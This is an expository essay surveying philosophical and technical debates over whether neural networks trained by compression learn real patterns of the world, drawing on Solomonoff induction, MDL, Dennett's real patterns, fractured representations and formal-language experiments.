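In a simple example, only two programs fit the string 010101. One takes 10 bits and repeats 01 forever, while the other takes 14 bits and prints 010101 followed by endless 1s. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the first program has 16 times the weight of the second, and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 16/17, or about 94%. If a 0 does appear, it rules out the second program.

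This method has a remarkable guarantee. Let the data come from a source μ whose probabilities some program can compute, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. That program is already in the mixture, with a weight of about 2^−K(μ). A code based on M is therefore never more than about K(μ) bits longer than a code based on μ itself, however long the data run. Limiting the extra bits also limits the errors. In the form that Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, take from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, the expected sum of squared errors satisfies

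Σ (M's probability of 0 − μ's probability of 0)² ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + c,

where the sum runs over every step of an endless binary sequence and c is a constant. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, and we ignore c, the total is at most 347. M can then be wrong by more than 0.1 on at most 34,700 steps on average, out of infinitely many.

This result about prediction strongly supports the view that good predictors find the world's patterns. Any computable regularity that keeps affecting the data will eventually show up in M's probabilities, even if no one specifies the kind of regularity in advance. But the guarantee covers only those probabilities, and it allows many errors if the source is complicated, as a source of text as varied as the internet's must be.

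### Do language models approximate it?

Wan and Mei argue that neural networks trained to compress do learn real patterns. For any text x, they build a program from a trained network. The program contains x compressed with the network and an arithmetic coder, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed. A universal machine runs the program, recovers x and then uses the network to continue it. Adding up the weights of these programs over all seeds gives M̄(x). These are only some of the programs in Solomonoff's sum, M(x), so M̄(x) can't exceed M(x). Training lowers the loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises M̄(x) towards M(x). Wan and Mei then calculate that the next-token probabilities derived from M̄ are approximately those of the network.

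The calculation depends on not counting the weights. Wan and Mei build the trained network into the universal machine, and they justify this by saying that its weights no longer change. In the theory, changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but for the smallest Llama-2 model that constant is about 112 billion bits, and those bits contain everything the model learned. If the weights aren't counted, a network that had memorised x would also give a very short program for x.

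Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, raise a different problem. A lower bound can rise without getting close to its target, because the programs that Wan and Mei leave out may account for most of the weight. They point out that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes that M̄ is close to M. The conclusion depends entirely on this assumption, since the last step of the calculation would work equally well for a badly trained network.

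Real training departs from Solomonoff's conditions in several ways.

| Solomonoff's guarantee requires | Training a language model involves |
|---|---|
| Every program as a candidate | Only what a network of fixed size can express |
| A weight of 2^−ℓ(p) for each program | A loss with no term for program length |
| A mixture of all programs that fit | One final set of weights |
| One endless sequence from one source | A finite collection, followed by use on other text |

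A network could still learn to behave like a Solomonoff predictor, as Zenil and colleagues accept. They tested whether 26 versions of existing language models do, using streams of digits produced by a set of 177,591 small programs. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that includes this code with a weight of one tenth can never need more than log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits more than the code alone. After 24 digits, the best model had used 4.5 bits more than the code, the median model 36.5 more and the worst 128 more. Over 256 digits, the gap for the three best models levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave the code a smaller weight, but the gap for others kept growing.

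So most of these models lack the property that makes Solomonoff's predictor safe to rely on. They were fairly small, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights, and streams of digits are very different from the text that language models mostly learn from. The result is evidence against calling them approximate Solomonoff predictors in general, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they have found the main regularities in ordinary writing.

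### Competence with a limited memory

A philosophical argument leads to a similar conclusion without the mathematics of universal prediction. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) starts from our need to know whom to rely on. A record of past success covers only situations that have already come up, so we look for people who understand how the parts of a subject fit together. A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, but a mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid and that a faulty thermostat can stop it circulating. The mechanic can therefore work out how to fix an unfamiliar fault.

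Nobody with a finite memory can store a separate answer for every case. Someone who is competent across many cases needs a model that generates the answers, and whatever the model predicts no longer needs storing. Queloz and Beckmann express the aim as finding the model M that minimises

L(D_future | M) + λL(M),

where λ sets how much simplicity matters. With λ = 1 this is the MDL sum, except that the data lie in the future. A learner has only past data to work with, so it may settle on a regularity that shortens the past and fails afterwards.

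Skeptics of this view don't think that compressing something is the same as understanding it. Johannes Kepler compressed Tycho Brahe's records of the planets into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand, but that wouldn't help anyone predict where Venus will be next month. Both methods exploit real patterns, but Kepler's laws describe how the planets move, while shorthand relies on patterns in the notation. Similarly, a language model may be compressing patterns in the world or only patterns in how people write about it.

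The best reply to this doubt is that the data are varied. Shorthand for one catalogue may be useless for another in a different notation, but the planets move the same way in both. Queloz and Beckmann make a related point about scope, noting that Kepler's laws do well on planets alone but Isaac Newton's give a shorter total once the data include moons, comets and tides. Data from millions of authors should likewise favour what those authors have in common. That includes the world, but also grammar, genres and popular misconceptions, which variety doesn't remove.

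The argument gives less support to the fourth premise. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that human understanding tends towards a few clear principles partly because people have to show others what they know and teach it to them. A network trained only for accuracy doesn't have to do this, so they expect it to reach "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to explain. Such a network could satisfy the third premise while its features remained very hard to identify.

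### What the view predicts

If the argument is right, better compressors should contain more of the structure that generated their data. The pixel experiments fit this expectation, but a test by Zenil and colleagues doesn't. They showed several predictors the first 16 bits of sequences generated by simple rules. Context-tree weighting, a statistical method, had a much lower loss on the next bit than a small neural network (0.81 against 6.89), yet both predicted only about 54% of the following 64 bits correctly. Methods that searched an explicit list of candidate rules got between 64% and 75%. But 16 bits is almost no data, and a loss of 0.81 is at best slightly better than tossing a coin, so the test is very weak evidence against a claim about excellent compressors of enormous datasets.

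If the view is right, what a network learns should also carry over to new conditions, because the rules of the world still hold when the style of the documents changes. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever suggested that a network that had learned why ordinary people act as they do could work out how a far wiser person would act, even if no such person had ever lived. Some theorists prove that an agent that can cope with enough changes must have learned a causal model. Others point to signs that separately trained networks come to represent things in similar ways, an idea known as the Platonic representation hypothesis.

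Sutskever has since become more critical of how well existing models carry knowledge over to new conditions. He told the same interviewer, in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". That is compatible with the argument if their compression is still far from the best possible. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that the regularities they have already found are mostly patterns in the world, because such patterns should have carried over.

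## The view that networks learn whatever their data and design make easy

Skeptics can accept that a low loss is a short code and still deny that it reveals much about the world. Many different internal models fit the same data equally well, so a low loss doesn't show which one is true. Training settles on a model that is easy for the network to learn, which depends on how people gathered the data and how engineers built the network. On this view, the regularities that Sutskever attributes to the world may come from the data collection or the network's design.

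### Equal loss, different models

The mildest version of the problem is relabelling. Suppose one linear step in a network produces activations h, and the next multiplies them by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix M, the first step could be changed to produce Mh and W replaced with WM⁻¹. Since WM⁻¹Mh = Wh, the outputs and the loss stay the same, but each neuron in that layer now carries a different mixture of information. This makes it risky to read meaning into single neurons, but a linear probe can absorb M into its coefficients.

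Two models can also give the same probability to everything in the data but differ about what causes what. Suppose storms come on 20% of days, and a barometer's needle falls on 90% of stormy days and 5% of the others. One model stores these three numbers and treats the weather as the cause. Another stores how often the needle falls (22% of days), the chance of a storm when it has fallen (82%) and the chance when it hasn't (3%), and treats the needle as the cause. Both models compress any weather diary to the same number of bits, and each needs three numbers, so even the full MDL sum can't distinguish them. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the first model still puts the chance of a storm at 20%, while the second puts it at 82%.

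*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this gap in general terms. Many representations agree on the observed data, but fewer also agree on the effects of interventions. A diary that included days when someone had pushed the needle would settle the matter, and internet text describes many experiments. Varied data therefore help, but they rule out only the rival models that the records contradict.

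### What counts as cheap

When several rules predict well, the MDL sum can favour an accidental one because it is short. For example, a network might have to label images of tissue as cancerous or not, when half of them are. Without a rule, each label takes one bit. A rule about the shape of the cells takes 400 bits to describe and is right 98% of the time. A rule about the tint of the dye takes 50 bits and is right 95% of the time, because the laboratory stained most of the cancerous samples on a different day.

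| Rule | Total bits for 1,000 images | Total bits for 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Shape of the cells | 541 | 14,544 |
| Tint of the dye | 336 | 28,690 |

Compression favours the tint on the small collection and the cells on the large one, with the switch at about 2,400 images. More data help here only because the tint predicts cancer less accurately than the cells do. If the two were equally accurate, no number of images from that laboratory would favour the cells. Experimenters have repeatedly found networks using shortcuts of this kind.

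The length of a rule also depends on which operations the network can use. A unit that computes a sine can produce any number of evenly spaced stripes by itself. Most modern networks use simpler units, such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A single layer of ReLUs needs at least one unit for every bend in the pattern, so its rule gets longer with each added stripe.

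Scientists also find that many theories fit their data, but they have other ways to choose among them. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) point out in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that both data and physical principles, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, constrained general relativity. They argue that the constraints on a network are generic, so its answers to new inputs rest almost entirely on patterns it extracted from its training data.

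### The cost of an interpretation

A pattern can also come from whoever reads the data. Tyler Millhouse made this point against Dennett in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). The Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was then a fellow, illustrates it with a dead salmon. Researchers scanned the fish with MRI and found a signal in its brain that correlated with taking another person's perspective. They meant the result as a warning to neuroscientists, who have to interpret their measurements heavily to map brain activity.

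With enough interpretation, a simple model can fit anything. Someone could pair each of 200 drips from a tap with a successive position of a glider in the Game of Life, then claim that the tap was a glider. The glider model is short and would predict each "position" perfectly. But the pairing is a list of 200 entries of about 18 bits each, or 3,600 bits, and it grows with every drip. For a real Life grid, one short program finds the glider however long the game runs. Millhouse therefore counts the interpretation as well as the model, so a pattern is less real the longer the program needed to translate the system's states into the model's.

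An extract in Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* says the translation will be simple when the physical states that count as one state of the model resemble each other and differ from those that count as another. Millhouse's companion article, *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), argues that the practice of data science also undermines Dennett's usual justification, which treats high-level models as compressed descriptions of fine-grained behaviour.

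When researchers read a concept from a network's activations, the probe is the interpretation. For a yes-or-no concept, one way to apply Millhouse's criterion is to ask whether

L(probe) + L(labels | activations, probe) < L(labels).

Suppose 1,000 labels record whether each of 1,000 places lies in the northern half of a country, at one bit per label. Describing a probe that reads one neuron out of 4,096 takes 12 bits to identify the neuron and perhaps eight more for a threshold. If the probe is right 95% of the time, correcting its errors takes 286 bits, for a total of 306. A linear probe on all 4,096 neurons, at eight bits per coefficient, takes nearly 33,000 bits. With so many more coefficients than examples, it could fit the 1,000 labels even if the network contained no information about geography.

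Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for the largest Llama-2 model holds up better. It had about 16,400 coefficients, fewer than the 79,170 coordinates in their full list, and it worked on places they had left out of the fitting. Testing on new cases is the best reply to Millhouse's worry, because an interpretation that is really just a list fails on anything missing from the list. A defender of probes can add that a network's next layer also starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a linear probe extracts only what the network could easily extract for itself. Researchers can also run their tools on an untrained network to see how much of a result comes from the tool.

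Like Kolmogorov complexity, Millhouse's criterion depends on the choice of programming language, and that choice could determine the result for something as small as a one-neuron probe.

### If every pattern is real

Millhouse wants a stricter test than Dennett's, whereas McAllister thinks no test can work. McAllister writes a dataset as a sum, E = A + R, where A is a pattern and R is the remainder. The list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 is the rising sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 plus the remainder 2, −1, 1, −3, 0. It is also the alternating sequence 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 plus 0, 0, 1, 0, 2. Any five numbers could serve as the pattern. Scientists make good use of this freedom. In measurements of photosynthesis in conifers, botanists have found a daily pattern, one lasting a few days and a seasonal one, and they trace each to a different process in the leaves.

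Dennett would answer that only some patterns compress the data. McAllister replies with a thought experiment. Some structure in the world produces a pattern P, which compresses a dataset better than a spurious pattern Q. We then keep that structure but rearrange everything else that affects the measurements, until Q compresses the new data better. The compression test now favours Q, although the cause of P is still at work. The weak point is the claim that Q is still spurious, because the rearranged surroundings now produce Q.

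McAllister would hardly object, since he thinks the world causes every part of a dataset, including the parts that researchers discard. For example, astronomers studying starlight used to treat the marks left by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere as noise. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those marks in their records to work out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. In *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010), McAllister also argues that distinct patterns are evidence of distinct structures in the world, a claim he calls a hunch in his 2026 chapter.

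If McAllister is right, finding that a network has learned a real pattern shows little, because almost any direction in its activations will track some pattern in its inputs, and all patterns are equally real. A defender of the opposite view has to show that networks learn useful patterns, such as ones that help predict new cases.

Prediction rules out most arbitrary patterns. If we pick at random from all the rules that fit a set of yes-or-no labels, the chance that our rule also gets the next 100 labels right is one in 2^100. McAllister objects that a pattern can always be said to fit new data with more noise, and that any limit on the acceptable noise is arbitrary. Code length, however, has a natural dividing line, because using a pattern to encode new data either saves bits or wastes them. McAllister also argues, correctly, that in a complete record of all observations, the order in which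 we checked them would be irrelevant. But held-out data, whenever they were collected, are valuable because nobody chose the pattern to fit them.

How much a held-out test rules out depends on where its data come from. Pizzochero and Ratti trained an image network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using small patches of slides from one Dutch hospital. They measured the probability that the network ranks a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.98 on unseen slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on slides from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently.

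They describe training as a search for Dennett's real patterns, some specific to one hospital and some common to both. An unseen slide from the first hospital contains the same mixture of patterns as the training slides. They therefore count a correct answer on it as an accommodation, the philosophers' term for fitting evidence that a theory was built to fit. In their view, success becomes partly a prediction only at the second hospital. So the usual held-out test can detect memorised answers and arbitrary rules, but not reliance on one hospital's way of staining. The small drop in performance between hospitals suggests that the network relied mainly on patterns common to both.

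Pizzochero and Ratti think that even the second hospital's patches mostly resembled the network's training patches. They measured how far each patch's activations lay from those of the ten nearest training patches, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.11 for patches the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it misclassified. They found a similarly low median, 0.17, for the correct answers of ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million weights, on proteins that entered a database five years after its training data ended. But these are distances between activations. A network that had learned to ignore staining would also place the two hospitals' patches close together, so we should expect a low score if it had learned the shared pattern.

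### Two networks that draw the same skull

The argument that many models fit the same data would matter less if training reliably found the orderly ones. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using small networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture and see how the network builds the final one.

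One of their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and picked the most interesting, and an algorithm mutated the networks behind their picks to produce the next generation. This process produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing its calculation. They then took the same architecture with random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

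Inside, the networks are very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork in which symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers. When the researchers varied single weights, the bred skull changed the width of its mouth or winked, while the trained one dissolved into meaningless distortions. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. (One weight in the bred apple does nothing but swing the stem.)

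Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do a job that one could do, such as drawing the two halves of a face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, perhaps in large language models too.

The disorder doesn't seem to come from relabelling of the kind the matrix M performs. When Kumar and colleagues redrew the activations along the directions in which they varied most, the trained network looked only slightly tidier. Varying the weights in random directions still changed the bred skull in orderly ways but distorted the trained one. Networks built entirely from ReLUs were also disordered.

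These results count against the premise that training comes near the shortest available description. Storing half a face and mirroring it should take fewer bits than storing both halves, and the bred network shows that the architecture can represent this solution. However, Kumar and colleagues distinguish good representation from compression. The shortest network for a skull might have no separate control for the jaw, because a single picture doesn't show that jaws move.

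This view does less damage to the premise about real patterns. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which applies Dennett's idea to linguistic structure in minds and neural networks, argues that a pattern can be real even if it doesn't correspond neatly to any single mechanism. The trained network draws a nearly symmetrical skull, but it has no single component that anyone could identify as its representation of symmetry. That is a problem mainly for the premise that networks hold regularities as identifiable internal structure.

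The comparison also gave the bred network an advantage. Its ancestors had drawn many other pictures, and they acquired symmetry long before any of those pictures looked like a skull, because people kept choosing images they liked. The trained network had only one picture to learn from. A large model's training data contains the same regularity in many settings, and storing it separately for each one becomes more wasteful as the number of settings grows. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on enough skulls might come to represent symmetry only once, and they suggest trying two, four and eight. They also accept that the architectures of large models may help.

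Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but each time it gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 gets such sums right. It may have merged several ways of counting into one or filled the gaps with more special cases, and its answers don't show which. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to persist longest at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is too little data to make separate mechanisms merge.

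## The views in between

Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that neural networks usually learn real patterns, but in pieces that they seldom join into a few general principles. On another intermediate view, which goes back to Dennett, the patterns are objective, though which ones a learner picks up depends on its senses, computing power and purposes.

### Real patterns in fragments

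Freeborn calls a pattern real if it meets Dennett's criterion and also predicts existing or future data clearly better than chance. The dye rule in the cancer example passes both tests, as long as the new slides come from the same laboratory. So Freeborn requires more than learning a real pattern before he says that a system understands something. He uses "understands" without implying that the machine is conscious.

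He sets three conditions. The system must contain a model that tracks regularities of its target (the thing it makes predictions about) without memorising the data. Stable bridge principles must connect the model to the target. And the system must be able to derive reliable predictions from the model.

To test for memorising, let p̂(ω) be the system's prediction about a situation ω, and let π be a change that makes no difference to the right answer, such as new lighting in a photograph of a cat. The system should satisfy

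p̂(π(ω)) ≈ p̂(ω)

for every such change. Restaining a tissue sample leaves its cells as they were, so a network that relies on the dye fails. Understanding comes in degrees on this account, since one model may survive more kinds of change than another.

But someone has to decide which changes are harmless, and Freeborn concedes that this depends on the investigator's interests. McAllister would object, because he accepts no test of reality that rests on an investigator's choices or presupposes which structures the world contains. A pathologist could reply that she knows from other evidence that dye doesn't cause cancer. The test therefore works best in subjects that people already understand.

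Bridge principles are the procedures that turn a situation into numbers for the network and turn its outputs back into claims about the situation. For the cat photograph, they include the camera's conversion of light into pixel values and the rule that picks the label with the highest score. Freeborn requires them to be fixed in advance and to run automatically, because otherwise an observer could supply the pattern afterwards, like the person who claimed that a dripping tap was a glider. So a probe that researchers fit later isn't part of the system's own competence, though it is evidence about the model.

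### Mars as a curve and as an orbit

In one example, Freeborn imagines that an inventor had presented Emperor Rudolf II with a mechanical neural network, and asks whether it could have understood the planets as well as Kepler did. Freeborn built two versions of the network and trained them on a subset of Brahe's observations of Mars. The data were 12 oppositions (dates when Mars stood opposite the Sun in the sky), each with a longitude and a latitude, and ten further sightings for triangulation.

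The baseline version takes a date and returns a position in the sky, using two learned curves made of straight segments, one for longitude and one for latitude. It reproduces the recorded positions and fills in the dates between them. Freeborn also credits it with capturing the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards. This seems generous, because oppositions come about 780 days apart and each loop lasts only about ten weeks. Such a curve is also straight after its last bend, so it can't predict any later loops.

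The other version learns the properties of an orbit, such as its period, orientation and eccentricity. It then uses fixed rules to calculate where Earth and Mars are on a given date and in which direction Mars appears. It learned a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern values of 687 and 0.093. An ellipse with that eccentricity is only 0.4% narrower than it is long, but the Sun is far enough off centre that Mars is 17% closer to it at the nearest point than at the farthest.

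New evidence also affects the two versions differently. A new sighting of Mars changes the estimated eccentricity in the orbital version, and therefore every prediction, while in the baseline version it mostly bends the curve near the date of the sighting. Freeborn borrows a term for this from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a hypothesis "monstrous" if evidence for one part of it does not support the others.

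Freeborn had given the orbital version the ellipse, the Sun's place at its focus and Kepler's law about the planet's changing speed, so the network only had to find the numbers. He accepts that one may doubt whether the understanding is the network's or its designer's. The example better supports the skeptics' claim about design, since networks trained on the same kind of record learned either a patchwork or a law, depending on what the designer set them to learn.

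### Why the fragments stay apart

Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis is that networks usually fall short of scientific understanding in three ways. Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the target. They don't derive what they learn from something more basic, as Newton derived Kepler's ellipses from gravity. And they unify phenomena only weakly, using many local rules where a few general ones would do.

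A network of ReLUs is a patchwork, because it divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a separate linear formula in each. A small change that carries an input across a border can therefore alter the network's behaviour abruptly. But a patchwork can still get a global property right. Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 adjustable numbers on a grid of 262,144 points in and around a doughnut-shaped surface. For each point, the network received only a number, which was zero on the surface. The surface it learned is made of flat facets but has exactly one hole. This is a modest success, because the hole was about 23 grid points wide and any close fit would have kept it.

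Freeborn offers three reasons why fragments are common. A flexible network can represent patchwork solutions as easily as unified ones. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it may find rules that work locally before it finds a general one. And once the loss is low, training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise. He cites a study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a table of memorised sums or the general rules of arithmetic. A unified solution usually needs both a simple regularity that the architecture can represent and some added pressure towards it, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

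Freeborn therefore disagrees in part with both main views. Like Sutskever, he thinks networks pick up regularities of their targets, but he doesn't expect a low loss to organise those regularities into anything like a theory. He accepts what Kumar and colleagues say about the disorder without concluding that the network has failed to learn about the world.

His position would be hard to defend if large models, under ordinary training, regularly replaced many special rules with one general mechanism, or if researchers tested the fragments one by one and found that nearly all of them reflected how people had collected the data. Another worry is that "real but fractured" fits almost any mixture of success and failure. His claim about causes is easier to test, because it implies that fragments should persist wherever nothing pushes the network towards simplicity.

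Misaligned variables also limit what people can learn from a network. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart asks when a network gives its users understanding, not whether the network itself has any. In 2021 a set of 32 networks with almost no meteorology built in forecast the world's weather nearly as well as a leading European model, and later networks did better than traditional models. To understand from such a network why a storm occurred, a forecaster would need an explanation that she can accept, justify and reason with, and scientists typically don't know whether the network contains one.

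### Learning language and learning the world

Freeborn argues that researchers should first establish whether a language model tracks the structure of human language, and then whether tracking that structure gives it a model of what the language describes. These are separate questions that need different evidence and different bridge principles. Sutskever treats them as one when he describes text as a projection of the world.

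According to Freeborn, a language model has a model of the world only if some of its internal variables reliably track regularities outside language. Its predictions must also stay stable under changes that don't affect those regularities. For instance, rewriting a travel guide as a poem changes the language but not the distance from Paris to Lyon. A variable should stay the same after the rewriting if it tracks that distance, but not if it tracks the stock phrases of travel guides. Freeborn's own examples come from geometry, astronomy, arithmetic and a board game, so they don't cover the case that Sutskever cares about most.

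### Two observers, one set of data

The other intermediate view starts from a story in "Real Patterns". Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates a lot of noise. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated but fails less often. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich with it, and that Brown has to work much harder for each prediction.

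Betting and compression measure the same thing here. At even odds, a gambler who bets the best fraction of his money each time doubles it, on average, once for every bit his pattern saves. Suppose Jones mispredicts 25% of the dots in a black-and-white series and Brown mispredicts 5%, but Jones can place four bets in the time Brown needs for one.

| | Jones | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Bits saved per dot, not counting the rule | 0.19 | 0.71 |
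| Bets per minute | 4 | 1 |
| Doublings of his money per minute | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Brown compresses the series far better, but Jones ends up slightly richer. Both patterns are real by Dennett's criterion, and the choice between them depends on how much effort calculation takes and how dangerous mistakes are.

Ladyman and Ross didn't want what is real to depend on how much noise an observer tolerates. As McAllister reads their definition, a pattern isn't real if another encodes the same data more compactly, so each dataset contains at most one real pattern. That is hard to reconcile with sea level measurements, in which oceanographers find several patterns with separate causes.

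Brown's pattern includes Jones's, so the two men could agree about what is there. Dennett also describes a case in which they can't agree. Each interprets a woman, Ella, by attributing beliefs and desires to her, and each predicts her behaviour well, but they sometimes predict opposite things. Each explains his own wrong predictions as noise. Dennett thinks that both interpretations could stay reliable and compact over the long run, with no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs.

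Someone could use both interpretations, and a large network could have room for both. If each man is right about 80% of evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, they agree 68% of the time and are right in 94% of those cases. Using both interpretations saves 0.46 bits per question, against 0.28 for either alone. But when the men disagree, the combination does no better than chance, so it doesn't show which of them is right.

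Creatures with other senses or interests might perceive patterns that people miss, and Dennett thinks those patterns would have been "there all along". A bird that tracks insects one at a time and an anteater that can treat a patch full of ants as a single resource both get fed. But Dennett doesn't accept every supposed pattern as real. He observes that people have grown rich by selling astrology's elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has done so by betting on them.

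### Minds as extractors of patterns

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, applies this view to people. He draws on a theory called predictive processing, according to which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its model of the world when the predictions fail. In the mathematical version, the brain holds a set of beliefs Q about what is causing its sensations and adjusts Q to lower

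KL(Q‖P) + average of log₂(1/P(sensations | cause)),

where P in the first term is what the brain believed beforehand, and the average runs over the causes that Q considers possible. The first term is the cost of changing one's mind, and the second is the cost of encoding the sensations. They correspond to the model and data terms of MDL.

Suppose a shape on the sofa is equally likely, beforehand, to be a cat or a cushion. Becoming certain of either takes one bit. If a cat would produce these sensations with probability 1/4 and a cushion with probability 1/64, encoding them takes two bits under the cat hypothesis and six under the cushion hypothesis. The cat hypothesis is therefore better, with a total of three bits rather than seven.

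Gładziejewski uses the same idea to explain why people see cats at all. The movement of a cat's paws predicts the movement of its body and tail, so treating them as one object shortens the description of what one sees. Treating a cat's whiskers, a pizza crust and the dust on a cupboard as one object would not shorten the description, because none of them predicts the others.

He holds that the patterns are objective, since nobody can choose whether a description shortens the signal. But evolution, development and learning shape the brain's model, so its balance between simplicity and accuracy reflects human needs. Sutskever's view gives a reason to expect all good compressors to settle on the same patterns, but Dennett's and Gładziejewski's do not. Dennett and Gładziejewski also reject the skeptics' claim that a learner's preferences make its patterns spurious. On their views, Freeborn's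 misalignment looks less like a fault, because a network with unfamiliar variables may be another kind of observer.

This objectivity has a limit, because a brain in a vat that received exactly the signals you receive would extract the same patterns, including doors and cats, even though a computer produced the signals. Gładziejewski accepts this and concludes that compression reveals the structure of the signal but not what underlies it. He describes a large language model as a compressed version of its training text, so on his reasoning its patterns are primarily patterns of text. People can also push the barometer's needle themselves, whereas a model that only predicts documents has to rely on reports of what happens.

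This view would be weaker if very different learners, with different data and designs, all arrived at the same patterns, because the observer would then have little to choose. It would also be weaker if the patterns networks find seldom helped compress new data. McAllister's argument that every pattern is real also challenges the view, because it would make astrology's patterns just as objective.

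### Where the four views part

- **Short descriptions.** Sutskever's argument needs training to come near the shortest description available. The skeptics and Freeborn expect it to stop at whatever works, while Dennett's criterion is satisfied by any description that beats the list.
- **Architecture.** For Sutskever, a large enough network can approximate any good compressor. The skeptics think that design decides which patterns are cheap, Freeborn that it decides whether the pieces join up, and Gładziejewski that it is part of any learner's point of view.
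- **Limited computation.** Some patterns may be out of reach for every efficient learner. Epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract, makes the observer's resources part of the mathematics.
- **Dataset and world.** The views disagree about how much of what networks learn comes from the way people collected the data, and about whether such regularities are always errors, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner doubts.
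- **Known rules.** In a small artificial world, researchers can check whether a network has recovered the rules, a set of local substitutes or an equivalent description in other variables.
- **Features in large models.** Sutskever's argument leads one to expect identifiable structure. The skeptics suspect the measuring tools, and Freeborn expects structure that is real but scattered.
- **Agreement between models.** If separately trained networks come to resemble each other, the cause may be the world they share, or it may be their similar data and designs. Dennett's view allows them to differ without either being wrong.

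## Whether training finds the shortest description

Sutskever's argument needs training to come near the shortest description of the data that the network can express. Ordinary training doesn't aim for this, because its loss leaves out L(H), the model term of the MDL sum. Engineers often add a penalty on the weights w, using either their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2, closely related to weight decay):

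loss + λ Σ|w|  or  loss + λ Σw²

The L2 penalty is a kind of code length. If a sender and receiver agree that weights follow a bell curve around zero, and fix the precision in advance, the length of the code for a weight grows with the weight's square. But this gives 127 a far longer code than 0.337, although 127 is simpler to write down.

### A network that counts

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), Lan, Chemla and Katzir found a case where it matters whether training finds the shortest description. They used an artificial language called aⁿbⁿ, whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab or aaabbb. After each a, the source adds another a with probability 0.7 and otherwise switches to b's. After the first b, anyone who has counted the a's can predict the rest of the string, including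 where it ends.

The researchers built a perfect network for this language by hand. It is an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, with only three memory cells. Two cells hold a constant 1. The third adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, so the string should end when the count reaches zero. Weights of 127 push the network's gates to their limits, which keeps the count from drifting. The network gives the right probabilities for any n.

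Then they trained networks of the same size in 3,360 ways, varying the amount of data, the penalty, the starting weights and the stopping rule. The best network trained on strings with up to 21 a's. It handled every string up to n = 72, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b missing. This network had developed a counter too, but its count drifted slightly below zero.

A better search might not have helped. Lan and colleagues scored the two networks and others near them under several objectives. The table gives the lowest score they found near each of the two.

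| Objective (lower is better) | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Both penalties favour the flawed network because the perfect one needs large weights. Cross-entropy alone doesn't favour the perfect network either. Another network, trained without a penalty or early stopping, reached a cross-entropy of 0.357 by fitting chance patterns in the sample, but its accuracy on the predictable parts of the test strings was only about 65%.

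The MDL objective reverses the ranking. It encodes each weight as a fraction, with a numerator and a denominator, so 127 takes about 19 bits and 0.337 (337/1000) takes about 41. The two networks fit the data almost equally well, so nearly all the difference in their MDL scores comes from the trained network's weights, which take more bits to encode.

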